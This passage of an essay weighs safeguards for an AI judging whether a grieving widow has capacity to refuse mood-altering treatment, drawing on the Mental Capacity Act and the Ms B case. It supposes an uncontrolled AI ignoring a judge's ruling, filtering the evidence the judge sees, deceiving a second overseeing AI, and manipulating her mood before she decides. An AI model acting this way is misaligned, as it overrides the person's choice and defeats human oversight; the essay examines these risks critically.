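The law's first safeguard is to presume that people have capacity. The Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists this among the Act's principles, along with helping people to decide and considering less restrictive options. But disputes about capacity under the Act are decided on the balance of probabilities, as the Legal Action Group notes elsewhere, so a probability slightly above 50 per cent is enough for a finding of incapacity. A designer could require an AI to be 99 per cent sure, but more people who lack capacity would then go without help. The AI would still be estimating the probability itself, and a higher threshold would give it a reason to find stronger evidence, but not to judge that evidence fairly.

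A better procedure would have the AI assess the widow's capacity to choose before asking for her decision, and apply the same standard whether she accepts or refuses. It should also limit how often the AI can repeat the assessment. This would make it harder for the AI to justify doubting her capacity only when it disagrees with her decision, though it might already have predicted her answer before the assessment.

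Ms B eventually got a decision from people who had not spent a year caring for her. Butler-Sloss recommended that hospitals involve the patient before bringing in an outside expert and, if possible, make the referral jointly. Ertle's findings suggest that outsiders have their own values, but they do not live with the patient's distress. Outside review depends heavily on humans controlling the AI. A judge can rule that the widow is competent, but an uncontrolled AI could ignore the ruling or choose which evidence the judge sees.

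A second AI that gained nothing from her relief could make the judgment and hold the key to the medicine cupboard. But the first AI might deceive the second or get the drug another way. If it could do neither, people would still have some control over it through the second AI, so it would not be uncontrolled in the sense that matters here.

The remaining safeguard is to take reversible steps first. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes an early essay by Feinberg that allows temporary intervention to establish whether a choice is voluntary. In the bridge case, this would mean holding the man long enough to ask whether he knows the danger, then letting him go if he does.

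But temporary measures can last a long time. The Trust argued that doctors could lawfully go on treating Ms B as long as she might lack capacity. Butler-Sloss agreed that doctors must care for patients in their best interests while a real doubt is being resolved, but said they must resolve it as soon as possible. An AI might leave the doubt unresolved indefinitely if nobody could hurry it.

An AI might also give the widow a seemingly reversible version of the treatment that wears off after a day. But if it asked her about the full treatment before the first dose wore off, she would be deciding with a mind the AI had already changed. A useful trial step would give her time or information without altering her mood.

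Reversible steps are the safeguard most likely to help when no human controls the AI. If a well-meaning AI wrongly doubts the widow's capacity but only delays its decision or gives her information, she can still correct the mistake herself. But this safeguard depends on the AI wanting to keep its steps reversible, and a strong enough wish to end her grief could outweigh that.

A designer who distrusted the AI's judgments of capacity could forbid it to alter the mind of any conscious adult who refuses. The AI could then only inform the person, wait, and physically prevent immediate serious harm. Under this rule, the widow would keep her grief, but the severely depressed man who believes he deserves to suffer would go untreated, even if treatment would have restored his ability to choose.
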